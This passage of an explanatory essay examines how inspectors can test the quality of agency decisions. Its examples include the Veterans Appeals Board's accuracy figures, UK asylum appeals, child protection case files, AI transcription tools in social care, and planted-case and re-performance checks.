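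The most direct protection against outcome bias is to hide the outcome. Somebody other than the reviewer can remove everything dated after the decision, such as a verdict, complaint or death certificate. The sample must also include cases that turned out well, or reviewers will guess that something went wrong. Removing documents takes extra work and sometimes hides useful evidence, such as a note showing that staff spotted and corrected their own mistake. To keep that evidence, the inspector can have reviewers grade in two steps. The reviewer grades the decision from the shortened file and locks the grade, then reads the rest and records any change with a reason. If most of the changes are downgrades in cases that ended badly, and reviewers cite nothing that the decision-maker could have known, the inspector should use the first grades.

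## Testing a published accuracy rate against later outcomes

An agency that grades its own decisions can check the grades against court rulings if some of those decisions are later appealed to a court. The Board of Veterans' Appeals is the last stage inside the US Department of Veterans Affairs for veterans who dispute a decision about their benefits, usually disability benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which can uphold the decision, reverse it or *remand* it (send it back for the Board to decide again).

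For over a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. In 2010 the Department's own general counsel questioned those figures because the court was sending so many cases back, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. SIEPR, the Stanford institute where the law professor Daniel Ho is a senior fellow, published that account.

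### A natural experiment

The accuracy rate came from a quality review programme that the Board set up in 1998. The Board picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random, and a team of full-time staff attorneys read them. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memo to the judge, who could then correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's official goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce remands.

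*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the quality review achieved the second goal. David Ames, a co-author, had run the review office and had come to suspect that its work did not help veterans.

The Board chose decisions for review at random, so the reviewed decisions differed from the rest only by chance. If it had sent the reviewers its hardest cases, a high remand rate among them might only have shown that they were hard. With random selection, if veterans appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court sent fewer back, and the gap was too large to be chance, the review must have caused it. This is a *natural experiment*, because the Board, for its own reasons, had already made the random assignment a researcher would have wanted.

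Ho and his co-authors found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. Their dataset was large enough to detect a modest benefit. If 5% of the 600,000 decisions were reviewed and 6% of all decisions ended in a remand, chance alone would rarely shift the reviewed group's remand rate by more than 0.3 percentage points. A programme that prevented one remand in ten would have lowered that rate by 0.6 points.

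However, the programme could change only a small share of decisions. In a year with a published accuracy of 94%, reviewers objected to 6% of drafts. If those drafts were no more likely than others to end in a remand, correcting every one would have prevented only 6% of remands. The lack of effect could mean that judges ignored the memos, that their corrections didn't help, or that reviewers flagged too few drafts or the wrong ones.

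The experiment also can't detect a benefit that both groups shared. A judge who learned from a memo about one draft may have written the next 50 more carefully, and nearly all of those would have been in the unreviewed group.

### How many of the passed decisions were bad

The most quoted result is that when veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. The 94% accuracy rate covers all the drafts in the sample, while the remand rate covers only the few decisions that veterans chose to appeal, so the result doesn't show that the Board's real accuracy was closer to 25% than to 94%.

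The share of decisions that veterans appeal comes from the Board itself. In comments printed in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Board stated that veterans do not appeal over 92% of its decisions. That figure is more recent than the experiment, but it gives a reasonable idea of the scale. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article by Ho and his co-author David Marcus, adds that veterans were about as likely to appeal a decision that reviewers had passed as one that nobody had reviewed. If veterans appealed 8% of the passed decisions and the court sent back 75% of those, then:

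lowest possible error rate = 0.08 × 0.75 = 6%

This counts every remand as an error and assumes that every decision nobody appealed was sound. The rate rises quickly if some of the unappealed decisions were also bad:

| Unappealed decisions that the court would have sent back | Error rate among all passed decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 75%, the same as for appealed ones | 75% |
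| All | 98% |

Remands alone therefore show much less than the three-quarters figure suggests. If reviewers passed 94 of every 100 drafts and at least 6% of those were bad, then at most 88 were sound. The published rate would be about six points too high, but being right 88% of the time would not be scandalous for an agency.

The minimum error rate is higher among decisions that veterans lost. The Board's total also includes cases that the veteran won and cases that the Board returned to the Department for more work, and those veterans have little reason to appeal. If such cases made up a third of the total, the remaining decisions would have an appeal rate of 12% and a minimum error rate of 9%.

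Going further requires knowing how good the unappealed decisions were. The 2021 report by Ho and colleagues found from this experiment that unappealed cases had about the same error rate as all cases. This doesn't justify the 75% row of the table, because no court graded the unappealed decisions, and the errors were presumably those that the Board's own reviewers had found. The comparison is also weak because over 92% of all cases are unappealed, so the two groups are almost the same. If reviewers found errors in 5% of unappealed decisions and 30% of appealed ones, the rate for all cases would be 7%, which is hard to distinguish from 5%. Comparing appealed with unappealed decisions would be more informative.

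### Whether a remand means the Board was wrong

The Board objects that a remand is poor evidence of a bad decision. Most remands come from an agreement between the parties rather than a judge's ruling. After a veteran appeals, lawyers for the veteran and the Department usually meet to try to settle. If they agree that the case should go back, they file a joint motion, and the court's clerk returns it. The Board told GAO that most of these motions rest on the "subjective opinions of party litigants" that the Board did not explain its decision adequately. It also pointed out that the law may have changed since the decision, in which case the Board's judge may have done nothing wrong at the time.

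The Board prefers to measure errors by counting reversals, of which there are only one or two dozen a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Since the Board decides around 100,000 cases a year, the minimum error rate on that measure would be about 0.02%. But the court reverses only when the Board's findings are clearly erroneous, a deferential standard that misses most ordinary mistakes. If a decision ignores a doctor's report, for example, and the court cannot tell whether the result was right, it will send the case back instead of reversing it.

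The Department also signs joint motions. Court officials told GAO that these motions generally involve an admission that the Department made a factual or legal error, or an agreement that the case needs more information. A busy government lawyer might concede a doubtful point to save time, so not every motion proves a fault. If half of remands reflected a real fault in the decision, the minimum error rate among passed decisions would fall from 6% to 3%.

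Ho and Marcus report that the Board's reviewers found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. Veterans' choice of which cases to appeal cannot explain that gap, because it affects both figures equally. The court may have been too strict, but a remand still delays the veteran's case, and the programme was supposed to reduce remands. Its reviewers therefore needed to anticipate the court's objections, and in most cases they didn't.

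The reviewers had low sensitivity to the faults that the court cared about. If the court found six times as many errors as the reviewers in every kind of case, a published error rate of 6% would correspond to 36%. This only indicates how large the understatement could be, because the ratio applies only to faults in reasoning and to decisions that veterans thought worth appealing.

### An agency that measures itself

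Ho and his co-authors argue that the programme's failure was "likely by design". Every error a reviewer recorded gave the judge a chance to fix a decision, but it also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Ho says an agency's performance measures affect its funding. From internal records, he and his co-authors conclude that the Board's need for a good score conflicted with correcting errors, and that reviewers were extremely deferential when counting errors.

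The score also did not fall when the Board's output rose by 62% in one year, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018. Each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, often with thousands of pages of evidence. One judge told the researchers that he was signing decisions he would never have signed in earlier years. Quality may have held up, but reviewers applied the measure so leniently that the score would have looked much the same if quality had fallen.

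A wish to look good may explain some of the leniency, but outside pressure may also have contributed. GAO (2002) criticised the Board for publishing a rate that understated its accuracy. Reviewers at that time also counted errors in a decision's format, which would not lead the court to reverse or remand it. Without the format errors, the rate for 2001 would have been 92%. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reported that the Department had taken steps to correct the calculation. Removing trivial errors was sensible, but if reviewers also miss most of the serious ones, the error rate will be very low.

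Judges' independence is another reason. Board officials told GAO that reviewers must respect a judge's discretion, so they look only for "undebatable" errors. That rule is fair for deciding when to tell a judge to change a draft, since a staff attorney's job doesn't include overriding judges on close questions. But it is a bad rule for measuring accuracy, because the public will take "94% accurate" to mean that 94% of decisions were right, when it means that 94% contained no undebatable error.

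The Board could keep the cautious rule for its memos and have reviewers record a second, stricter grade for the statistics. It could also have outsiders assign that second grade. Ho and colleagues warn in the 2021 report that reviewers from outside the division that decides cases are more independent but tend to know less about the work, while insiders have the expertise but also a conflict of interest. Independence seems more important for the published figure, and a panel of insiders and outsiders could provide some independence and some expertise.

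### GAO's review and the Board's response

By the time GAO examined the programme, a 2017 law had created a new appeals process alongside the old one, and the Board was calculating a separate accuracy rate for each. Every month, it sampled about 137 drafts under the old process and 164 under the new. Reviewers used checklists, and a draft counted as an error only if most of the review attorneys and their chief agreed. The judge could contest the finding and, even if it stood, decline to fix the draft.

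In the 2022 financial year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions under the new process, an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just short of the Board's 92% goal. GAO applied that error rate to all 23,529 decisions under the process and estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 may have contained errors, unless judges corrected them first. The Board did not check whether judges had made those corrections, so its accuracy rate measured the quality of drafts rather than the decisions veterans received.

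The Board's documents put the margin of error at about 1.5 percentage points for a full year, so sampling risk was not its main problem and reading more drafts would have made little difference. Meanwhile, the court sent back over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed between 2019 and 2022, in whole or in part.

Judging by GAO's figures, reviewers and the court were also looking for different things. Of the errors that reviewers found under the new process, 31% were improper remands, in which the Board had sent a case back to the Department for unnecessary work. Another 14% were failures to address an issue, and 12% were failures to address one of the veteran's arguments. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations. The categories overlap, since a decision that ignores an argument is also badly explained. But the court would seldom see improper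 remands, the error reviewers found most often, because a remand leaves the case open and the veteran usually has no final decision to appeal.

One official at the Board calculated the accuracy rates, and nobody checked the work. The Board had no written procedure and had lost the original error data for 2019 and 2020. GAO tried to reproduce the rates for those years from data the Board had reconstructed from old memos and emails, but the results did not match the Board's. For most of the period, the Board had also recorded why the court sent cases back, but it had not studied those reasons.

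GAO made four recommendations. The Board agreed to monitor what judges did with the reviewers' feedback, and agreed in principle to write down its method and to investigate the causes of errors and remands. It refused to study how consistently its judges decide similar cases, saying that forcing them to be consistent would interfere with their independence. GAO replied that it wanted the Board to study consistency, not enforce it. GAO's position seems right, because the Board could correct a shared misunderstanding of a rule without telling anyone how to decide a case.

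The Board has since carried out two of the recommendations, according to GAO's progress record to July 2025. In December 2024 it adopted a written procedure under which a second official, from the budget office, certifies the calculation. Judges now have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and the Board reports that most say yes. The Board could make this figure more reliable by comparing the final decisions with the drafts. It also sends judges monthly reports on their remanded decisions and has hired a consultant to study causes. GAO still listed that recommendation, and the one on consistency, as open.

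None of the changes that GAO lists affects what counts as an error. But the Board has renamed its "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate". The new name is less misleading, though vaguer, because it doesn't imply that decisions not counted as errors were correct.

### Asylum decisions in the UK

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, also samples its decisions and scores their quality. People whose claims it refuses can appeal to an independent tribunal, so its scores can again be compared with an outside result. Unlike the American court, the tribunal decides for itself whether the person needs protection, and it can consider evidence that the official never saw, such as a new medical report or news of a coup. A successful appeal is therefore weaker evidence of a poor decision than a remand for inadequate reasoning.

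These figures could easily mislead. Suppose the Home Office grants 500 claims and refuses 500, and that 400 of those refused appeal and 200 win. Successful appeals then amount to 50% of appeals, 40% of refusals and 20% of all decisions. If internal reviewers passed 80% of all decisions, the 20% they failed would appear to match the last figure exactly. Yet the decisions they failed might mostly be grants, which claimants have no reason to appeal, and they might have passed nearly all the refusals that the tribunal overturned.

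Annual appeal totals also mix decisions from different periods, because the tribunal may hear an appeal long after the refusal. If the quality score falls this year while the success rate of appeals stays the same, the tribunal may not yet have heard appeals against the worse decisions.

### Linking grades to outcomes

To avoid these problems, an agency has to follow individual cases. It can keep the reviewer's grade for each sampled decision, wait until the time for appeals has passed, and then compare how often the court sent back decisions that passed review with how often it sent back those that failed. If the grades reflect errors that matter to the court, it should send back a larger share of the failed decisions.

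The Board's programme was badly suited to this comparison because judges could correct failed drafts before issuing them. If a failed draft led to a decision that survived appeal, the draft might have been sound all along, or the judge might have corrected it because of the memo. Comparing passed decisions with unreviewed ones, as Ho and colleagues suggest, is easier but less sensitive. When reviewers pass 94% of a random sample, the passed group is nearly the same as the whole caseload, so its remand rate can hardly differ much. An agency could prevent corrections from affecting the original comparison by having reviewers grade a small random group of drafts without reporting the results to the judge. Some veterans would then receive decisions with errors that a reviewer had noticed, which is hard to justify unless somebody corrects them soon afterwards.

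An agency could check unappealed decisions by asking outside lawyers to read a random sample and predict which ones the court would send back. The lawyers should also read some decisions the court has already ruled on, without knowing the results, to show how well they predict. If they predict well and expect the court to return 25 of 100 unappealed decisions, then using the Board's figures, the error rate among all passed decisions would be about 29%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 38%. That interval is narrow enough to be useful, whereas the range without the sample is 6% to 98%.

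## Whether a record shows judgement or only procedure

Imagine two local authorities that each decided 100 times last year whether a child in foster care should go home. At the first, a social worker and her manager read the reports, phoned the school, argued about the risks and wrote down their reasons. At the second, the manager sent children home whenever foster places ran short, and a social worker then filled in a template with headings for the risks, the child's wishes, the alternatives and the reasons. By coincidence, the two sets of files are identical.

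An inspector who reads the files has to give both authorities the same grades. Reading more files, applying a stricter standard or adding a second reviewer would not help. The authorities differ in what they would have done if the facts had been different. If the school had reported fresh bruises, the first would have kept the child in care, while the second would have sent the child home anyway and written something else in the template.

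To tell judgement from mere procedure, the inspector needs evidence outside the finished record. The people who took part could describe what they discussed. The computer system may hold earlier, timestamped drafts. Somebody else could decide the same cases from the original evidence, or the inspector could submit a case with altered facts and see whether the decision changes.

Real files would rarely match so closely. The second authority's decisions would follow its supply of foster places, and an inspector might notice this by comparing the dates of returns home with the number of vacancies. Quick decisions can also be good, since an experienced social worker may see the right answer at once and work out the reasons while writing. The test is whether the evidence could have changed the decision, and a fluent writer can make it seem that it could have when it could not.

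### Better records without better decisions

Critics of inspection argue that it pushes organisations towards the second kind of file:

1. Inspectors grade what staff have written.
2. Staff learn what earns a good grade.
3. They write better records without making better decisions.
4. Scores rise, and the inspector reports an improvement.

Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, made a version of this argument after the education secretary asked her in 2010 to review child protection in England. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) drew on *The Audit Society* (1997) by the accounting scholar Michael Power. In this account, auditors used to listen while people explained how they had done their work. Pressures of cost and time then led them to check an organisation's internal systems of control instead, and written records gained "a new dominance". An inspector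 who reads case files is closer to the work than an auditor who checks control systems, because each file is about a particular child, but still sees only what somebody chose to write.

The second step is hard to dispute. Munro points out that managers can ensure that staff follow procedures and keep good records, but nobody can guarantee a child's safety. If a child is hurt, the authority can defend itself by showing that its staff followed procedure. By 2009 some social workers were spending up to 80% of their time on paperwork.

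KPMG's staff took the third step to an extreme. They revised working papers after the audit, when the changes could impress an inspector but could not alter the opinions investors had already received. Most writing for inspectors is legal and happens while the case is still open, so it is harder to distinguish from ordinary good record-keeping.

A long record may reveal little about the work behind it. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) analysed 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians at a San Francisco hospital. In a typical note, the clinician had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported the other 36% from elsewhere in the record. Much of the copying was probably harmless, since a doctor has no reason to retype a patient's medical history every day. But an inspector can't judge from the length of such a note how carefully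 the doctor examined the patient that day.

Power described two responses to audit. In *decoupling*, organisations produce records for the auditor but work as before. In *colonisation*, the auditor's priorities take over the work itself. The third step of the critics' argument describes decoupling, but Munro was at least as worried about colonisation. She found that fixed deadlines for assessments distorted practice, and that even dedicated social workers could feel pressure to put a performance target ahead of a child's needs. If she is right, an organisation's records may improve while its decisions get worse.

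Her evidence came from consultations, earlier research, about 550 survey responses and an analysis of how the system's parts affect each other. This evidence makes the mechanism credible, but she did not measure the quality of decisions and records over the same years to see whether they diverged. She also stressed that these pressures "push but do not compel", and that some authorities had found ways to resist them.

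The fourth step follows by arithmetic if the first three are right. Suppose 70% of an authority's decisions are sound. At first, staff explain their decisions badly, so 60% of the sound decisions and 20% of the unsound ones pass inspection. The authority then trains its staff to write for inspectors, and the pass rates rise to 95% for sound decisions and 60% for unsound ones.

| | Before training | After training |
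|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are really sound | 70% | 70% |
| Files that pass inspection | 48% | 84.5% |
| Unsound decisions among the files that pass | 12.5% | 21% |

The score rises by 36.5 points without any change in the decisions. About two-thirds of the increase comes from sound decisions that staff now explain properly, which helps anyone who relies on the file later. The rest comes from unsound decisions that now look good. A pass is also less reassuring, because about one in five passing files now records an unsound decision, up from one in eight.

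### Case notes drafted by AI

A detailed and specific note no longer reliably shows that somebody spent time on it, because many social workers now use AI tools that record a conversation and draft the official document from it. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool last year. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Imogen Parker works, studied these tools through 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities.

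Oliver Bruff, a researcher on that study, presented the findings at a webinar in February 2026, which CELCIS published as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Many of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could pay more attention to a child without having to take notes. But the tools also generated false content. One draft recorded signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, and the social worker noticed and deleted the passage before it reached the authority's system. Other drafts named the wrong people, or described the weather instead of a child's distress at her parents' arguments.

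The social worker who held the conversation is responsible for checking the draft, but there is little agreement on what that involves. Some of those interviewed skimmed the text for two minutes and pasted it into the system, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. Nobody reported errors in their own filed records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Perhaps the people who agreed to an interview were more careful than most, or they may have missed some of their own errors.

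Even a careful reader may miss the slant in a summary. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias, which is harder to spot in a single note than a false statement. An inspector who read many notes from the same tool would have a better chance of noticing it.

How often errors reach the files is unknown. According to CELCIS, many local authorities have judged the tools mainly by how much time they save. A fair assessment would also compare the drafts with the notes that overworked social workers write themselves, and Parker accepts that the drafts may be as good or better. To find out, somebody would have to check both kinds of note against recordings of the same conversations.

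Medicine has the same problem. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found both kinds of error. It adds that regulators treat none of the 27 tools in use as a medical device. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that Ontario's Auditor General found the province had approved suppliers whose tools produced inaccurate notes. Officials replied that doctors must review each note and that there had been no reports of harm to patients. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no patients were harmed, because a doctor who relies on a false note may never learn that it was false.

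In family courts, a false note could affect where a child lives. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". Some police forces have banned the tools from joint meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy.

An accurate note can also hide a lack of judgement. A tool that summarises a visit may supply a plausible analysis of the risks, which a busy social worker may agree with and file. That takes less thought than working out the risks independently, but the finished file looks the same.

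Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that his council avoids this by using the tool only as a "Dictaphone and a typist". Staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it. Their managers then check that the records are personal to the child and do not look as if AI wrote them. Checking that a record is personal to the child is sensible. Checking whether it looks AI-written mostly tests style, and a social worker could pass by rewording a few sentences. A manager would learn more by picking a note and asking its author about the child.

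The public seems to care a lot about the human check. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. It described a care assessment in which a social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the result, or used the tool with no mention of a check. The carers were broadly content with checked AI notes and much more negative when no check was mentioned. Their support therefore depends on a check that may take two minutes or several hours.

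Ofsted (2025) does not require its inspectors to look for AI use, though they may ask how a local authority makes sure that AI summaries of child protection conferences are accurate. The authority could answer with a policy document, but inspectors would get better evidence by asking for the original draft and the edited note in each sampled case. They also need to know which notes began as AI drafts so that they can compare them with the notes that did not.

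### Why written reasons are still useful

Written reasons are still useful when they are specific, because an inspector can check the claims in them. If a prosecutor writes that the CCTV does not cover the door where the witness was standing, an inspector can watch the footage. The prosecutor could not safely invent that claim without watching the footage herself, which is most of the work. Nobody can test a statement like "I have considered the unused evidence", and HMCPSI rightly marked such statements down.

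An inspector can pick a few factual claims from each file and trace them to their sources. With three claims from each of 30 files, the inspector checks 90. If 2% of all claims are false, the inspector has an 84% chance of finding at least one false claim. The chance is lower if the false claims cluster in a few files, as they probably do.

AI drafting weakens this defence, because a tool can produce specific details without effort from the person who files them. This makes tracing more important, since it can expose invented facts, but tracing can't show that a true fact influenced the decision. The second authority could have quoted the school accurately and still ignored what it said.

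Having to give reasons can also improve people's thinking. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and about how people reason more than about a particular result. People who know what the audience thinks tend to drift towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

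Inspectors of case files meet some of these conditions. They are usually well informed, they have a legitimate reason to ask, and most care about accuracy. However, staff often know exactly what inspectors will check, and many write their reasons after they have decided. An inspector who reads one file in 400, as at CPS Direct, probably also has less effect than a manager who will ask about the case the next morning.

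An organisation could get more of the benefit by asking staff to set out the evidence and the main options before they decide. It should still publish its standard, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but reviewers should not reveal which result they favour in a particular case.

### Interviews and observation

The simplest way to go beyond the file is to ask the person who made the decision. Ofsted's inspectors already meet practitioners when they examine a child's case. The inspector should ask questions before the social worker has a chance to reread the file, such as what worried her most, what else she considered and what would have changed her mind. A social worker who thought hard about the case can usually mention something that isn't in the file, such as a grandmother's letter that nearly persuaded her, while one who filled in a template for a decision already made may only be able to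 repeat its headings. If two people took part, the inspector can interview them separately and compare their accounts.

An inspector who reads 100 files might choose only ten at random for interviews, because two 45-minute interviews per case would take 15 hours. Interviews also depend on memory. After six months, an honest social worker with a heavy caseload may have forgotten why she made a decision, while a confident colleague may invent a good explanation on the spot. Some experts make sound decisions that they struggle to explain. A poor interview is therefore a reason to look further into a case, but not enough alone to fail the decision.

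Munro wanted inspectors to keep reading files but also to watch the work, for example by sitting in on a child protection conference or joining a social worker on a family visit. She also wanted them to talk to the children and to arrive unannounced. She based these recommendations on her analysis and consultations, not on a trial showing that inspectors who watch the work grade it more accurately. But inspectors have since moved in this direction. Under Ofsted's *Social care common inspection framework (SCCIF)*, inspectors of children's homes spend less time on policies and procedures and more on how the home affects the children. The framework states that a judgement is "not derived from a checklist".

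Watching a meeting shows whether people deliberate, but it covers only a few current decisions, and staff may take more care than usual because they know an inspector is in the room. Inspectors could learn more from each observation by waiting a week and then reading the note that the authority filed. If the note describes an argument that never took place, or leaves out one that did, the authority's other files may be inaccurate in the same way. This comparison would also be a good test of AI-drafted notes.

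### Timestamps and earlier drafts

Many computer systems record when someone opened, changed or approved a document. Suppose a manager approves a 40-page report 90 seconds after it arrives. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, the report would take 80 minutes to read. Either the manager had seen an earlier version or he did not read it. HMCPSI found a milder version of this pattern at CPS Direct, where reviews completed in under 90 minutes tended to be poor.

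The order of events can reveal as much as their timing. If staff wrote the risk assessment three days after the child went home, it cannot have informed the decision. If they wrote it beforehand and revised it when the school's report arrived, the report probably made a difference.

Reading times are easy to collect where the system already records them. A very short time can show that nobody read the report, but a long time is weaker evidence that someone did, because the manager may have left it open while doing something else. Once staff know that inspectors look at reading times, some will leave documents open on purpose. Close monitoring of keystrokes and screens would also feel like surveillance and push the real discussion into telephone calls.

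The edit history may also be in a different system from the case record. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff edit the AI draft and then copy the result into the council's case management system, according to CELCIS. An inspector who looked only at that system would see only the finished note, and would need the transcription tool's records to find out what the social worker had changed.

Ofsted is developing a tool that deals with this problem. *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, its transparency record from November 2025, describes software that uses the inspector's written evidence to suggest wording for three sections of a children's home inspection report. Ofsted plans to keep the unedited AI text as version 1 and the inspector's edited report as version 2. Anyone with access to both could see what the inspector added, removed or left unchanged.

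The tool also requires inspectors to enter their final judgement before it generates any text, so that the draft cannot influence the judgement. At the second authority, too, the decision came before the reasons. That order is reasonable here if the inspector has already weighed the evidence, but readers cannot tell from the two versions of the report whether that happened. The tool might also produce a convincing case for a wrong judgement. Ofsted could test this by entering wrong judgements for some old inspections and seeing whether its quality checkers object. It could include this test in its planned evaluation of 20 historical cases.

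The number of edits made to a draft is hard to interpret. Abridge, which makes a tool for doctors, monitors how much doctors change the tool's drafts, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). A doctor who changes nothing may have received an excellent draft or may not have read it.

### Dissent and rejected options

People who deliberate often disagree, and some of that disagreement should appear in the record. If 30 of every 100 decisions are close calls, as in the earlier example, two people who judged all 100 cases separately would disagree on about 15 of them. If 100 files from such an organisation contain no disagreement, the second person may be following the first, or staff may be settling their differences before they write anything down.

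A recorded objection is useful because an inspector can ask the person who raised it whether the file's account is fair. The file should therefore name that person, give their reason and explain why the objection failed. Rejected options can also be evidence of judgement, if a sensible person might have chosen them.

These entries are quick to read, but staff can easily fake them. If a template has a heading for alternatives, people will soon learn to write that they considered doing nothing and rejected it as unsafe. An inspector can check whether the same rejected option appears in file after file, and whether an objection ever changed the result. The absence of dissent is harder to interpret. Social workers know that a court may read their notes, and a junior employee may not want to contradict a manager in writing. Staff will also soon stop recording objections if the organisation punishes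 them for it.

### Taking the decision again

Re-performance is a better test if the second person does not know what the first one decided. The second person also needs to see the original evidence, such as the school's report or a recording of the interview. If the social worker left the school's concerns out of the file, anyone who works only from the file will probably reach the same conclusion as she did.

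*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a trial among food safety inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle. Daniel Ho and the county's health department randomly assigned half of the inspectors to a peer review programme. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the programme spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair visited restaurants together, took turns leading the inspection and scored the violations separately. They then discussed their differences, and weekly meetings covered the rules that caused the most confusion.

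The inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when looking at identical conditions. Nobody could have discovered this by reading inspection reports, because a report with no violations looks the same whether the kitchen was clean or the inspector overlooked a broken refrigerator.

Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to make them more consistent. Stanford Lawyer attributes the increase to inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

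Because the assignment was random, the programme very likely caused the increase. It is less certain that the inspectors became more accurate, since nobody had an independent list of the violations in each kitchen. They might have started citing trivial faults. But the extra citations came from inspectors who had been unusually lenient, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

The programme took each inspector about 16 working days. Some of that time was productive, because the pairs still inspected restaurants. If a pair covers as many restaurants in a day as one inspector would alone, the programme reduces the group's output by about a tenth while it lasts. King County evidently thought the programme was worth the time, because it made peer review standard practice.

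This method works when two inspectors can look into the same refrigerator, but it is harder to apply to old cases because nobody can visit a family as it was six months ago. It suits decisions for which the original evidence survives, such as a charging decision based on statements and video.

Competent reviewers often disagree, so a different answer doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. The inspector can allow for this by having two people re-perform each case. If they disagree with each other in 15 of 100 cases and with the original decision in about 15, the original decision-maker disagrees with them no more often than another competent person would. If they disagree with the original decision in 35, something else is probably influencing the decisions, such as a shortage of foster places.

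Re-performance checks the decision but not the reasoning behind it. When the second authority sent home a child who would have been safe there anyway, the reviewers would agree with the decision, however the authority had reached it.

### Planted cases

An inspector can also submit a case with a known fault. For example, the inspector could add a school report of fresh bruises to an old file and send it through the normal process. Of the two authorities in the thought experiment, only the first would change its decision, so this test comes closest to telling them apart.

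Scientific journals have tried this on the experts who review papers before publication. Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for a medical journal (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of fewer than three of the nine errors. A short training course made little difference. An editor who received those reviews in the ordinary way could not have known how much the reviewers had missed.

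An inspector can learn a lot from a handful of planted cases. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of serious faults has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row. If the reviewer catches ten out of ten, the inspector can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 74% of faults of that kind.

Whoever plants a case has to write a believable file and make sure that no police officer sets out for an invented address. A planted case also takes up time that staff could have spent on a real child. Someone senior should know about the test and be able to stop it. Staff may resent being deceived by their employer, so it is better to announce that such tests will happen, without saying when. The announcement may also make people more careful with every case.

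The result can be misleading if staff recognise the fake, perhaps because no colleague has heard of the family, or if the planted fault is more obvious than real ones. For example, a reviewer who notices a missing signature may still overlook a weak argument.

### Two hundred approvals in a row

Inspectors often look at how frequently a reviewer says no. Suppose a senior manager has to approve every care plan and has approved the last 200. If she would normally reject 5% of plans, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of such a run is:

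0.95^200 ≈ 0.00004

That is about one in 28,500, so she almost certainly rejects fewer than 5% of the plans that reach her. The method used earlier for clean samples puts her rejection rate at no more than about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

The run does not show why the rate is so low. Her staff may filter out the bad plans before she sees them, or she may approve whatever arrives. The table gives the chance of 200 approvals under several combinations, assuming she never rejects a good plan.

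| Plans reaching her that deserve rejection | Share of those she catches | Chance of 200 approvals in a row | Bad plans approved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 0.004% | 0 |
| 5% | One in five | 13% | 8 |
| 5% | None | 100% | 10 |
| 0.1% | All | 82% | 0 |
| 0.1% | None | 100% | 0.2 |

An excellent organisation with a careful manager has an 82% chance of producing an unbroken run of approvals, and a poor one whose manager signs everything is certain to produce one. The run therefore hardly helps an inspector tell them apart, even though the poor organisation has approved about ten bad plans and the excellent one has approved none. An inspector who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chances at 45% for the excellent organisation and 55% for the poor one.

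Munro gives a similar example from child protection. A local authority may remove few children from their families because its staff help parents keep them safe, or because the staff fail to recognise danger. Inspectors' records are ambiguous in the same way. Ho cites a study of 40 inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%. A clean report from the least observant of them would be much weaker evidence of compliance than one from the most observant.

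A few rejections would not be enough to show judgement either. If the manager knew that inspectors distrust unbroken runs of approvals, she could reject one plan in 20 over its formatting. An inspector should read the rejected plans to see whether they had serious faults, and should also look at any conditions the manager attached to her approvals.

The next step is to find out what happened before the plans reached the manager. If staff filter plans properly, there should be drafts that somebody withdrew, sent back or rewrote, and the inspector can count them. The manager may also have made many of her objections in conversation, so that staff revised a plan before formally submitting it. In that case she is scrutinising the plans, but those objections will not appear as rejections in the log.

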